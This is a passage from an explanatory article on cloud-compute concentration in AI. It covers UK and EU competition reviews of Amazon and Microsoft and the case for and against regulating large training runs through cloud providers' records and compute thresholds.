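The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in 2024 and 2025 that the same three partnerships didn't qualify for investigation under merger law, though it found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, but not control. In July 2025, a CMA inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched providers each year. The group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose special rules on them. Both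 companies disputed the findings and described the market as highly competitive.

In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, and aimed to finish in about a year. Amazon argued that this designation could raise costs and discourage innovation. Another EU law, the Data Act, will probably affect customers sooner. From January 12, 2027, it bans cloud companies from charging customers to switch providers.

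Lower switching charges help a company move its files to another cloud provider, but they don't make code for one accelerator run on another or ensure that the new provider has GPUs available. They should therefore help most with ordinary cloud services, and with AI mainly when supply is plentiful.

### Oversight of large training runs

Some researchers see an advantage in having few owners. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that governments can regulate compute more easily than data or algorithms. Large clusters are hard to hide, their capacity can be measured, and their owners can deny access to them. The supply chain is also concentrated, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few companies.

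Suppose a law applies to training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in a California law that took effect in January 2026. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. On 30,000 H100s, the run would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 990 \times 10^{12} \times 30{,}000} \approx 8.4 \text{ million seconds}$$

or about 97 days. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, it would cost around $165 million. A cloud company would certainly notice such a customer. It knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, and can calculate the most operations they could have done without seeing their code or data.

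*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that cloud companies verify customers' identities, keep records of heavy use and report it to governments. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for foreign customers in January 2024 but hadn't finished it when the administration changed a year later. Current laws mostly require developers to report instead. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer has to notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Records from cloud companies would let a regulator check whether developers had complied.

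Reporting by cloud companies leaves a large gap, because many leading developers own the compute they use. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceX's AI business accounted for about half of the compute used by five leading American developers in December 2025. When Google trains a model on its own TPUs, no outside cloud company can report it, so regulators would have to inspect Google directly.

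Critics also object to the concentration itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policies to keep AI in a few hands create single points of failure and make society less resilient. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute regulation could threaten privacy and centralize power, and recommend regulating only the largest runs.

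The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A regulator needs to know where the large clusters are and have the right to inspect their records, and it could meet both needs almost as well with 50 owners as with five. With only five, inspection is cheaper, but each company has more influence over the regulator.

Fixed thresholds will become harder to enforce, no matter who owns the chips. The same 97-day run needs only about 12,000 recent Blackwell GPUs, which use roughly 24 megawatts, and many neoclouds have sites of that size. A developer could also split the work among several clouds so that none saw the whole run, although slower connections between sites would make training less efficient. As Sara Hooker points out in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), better methods keep letting smaller runs match older large ones, so some capable models will never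 reach the threshold.
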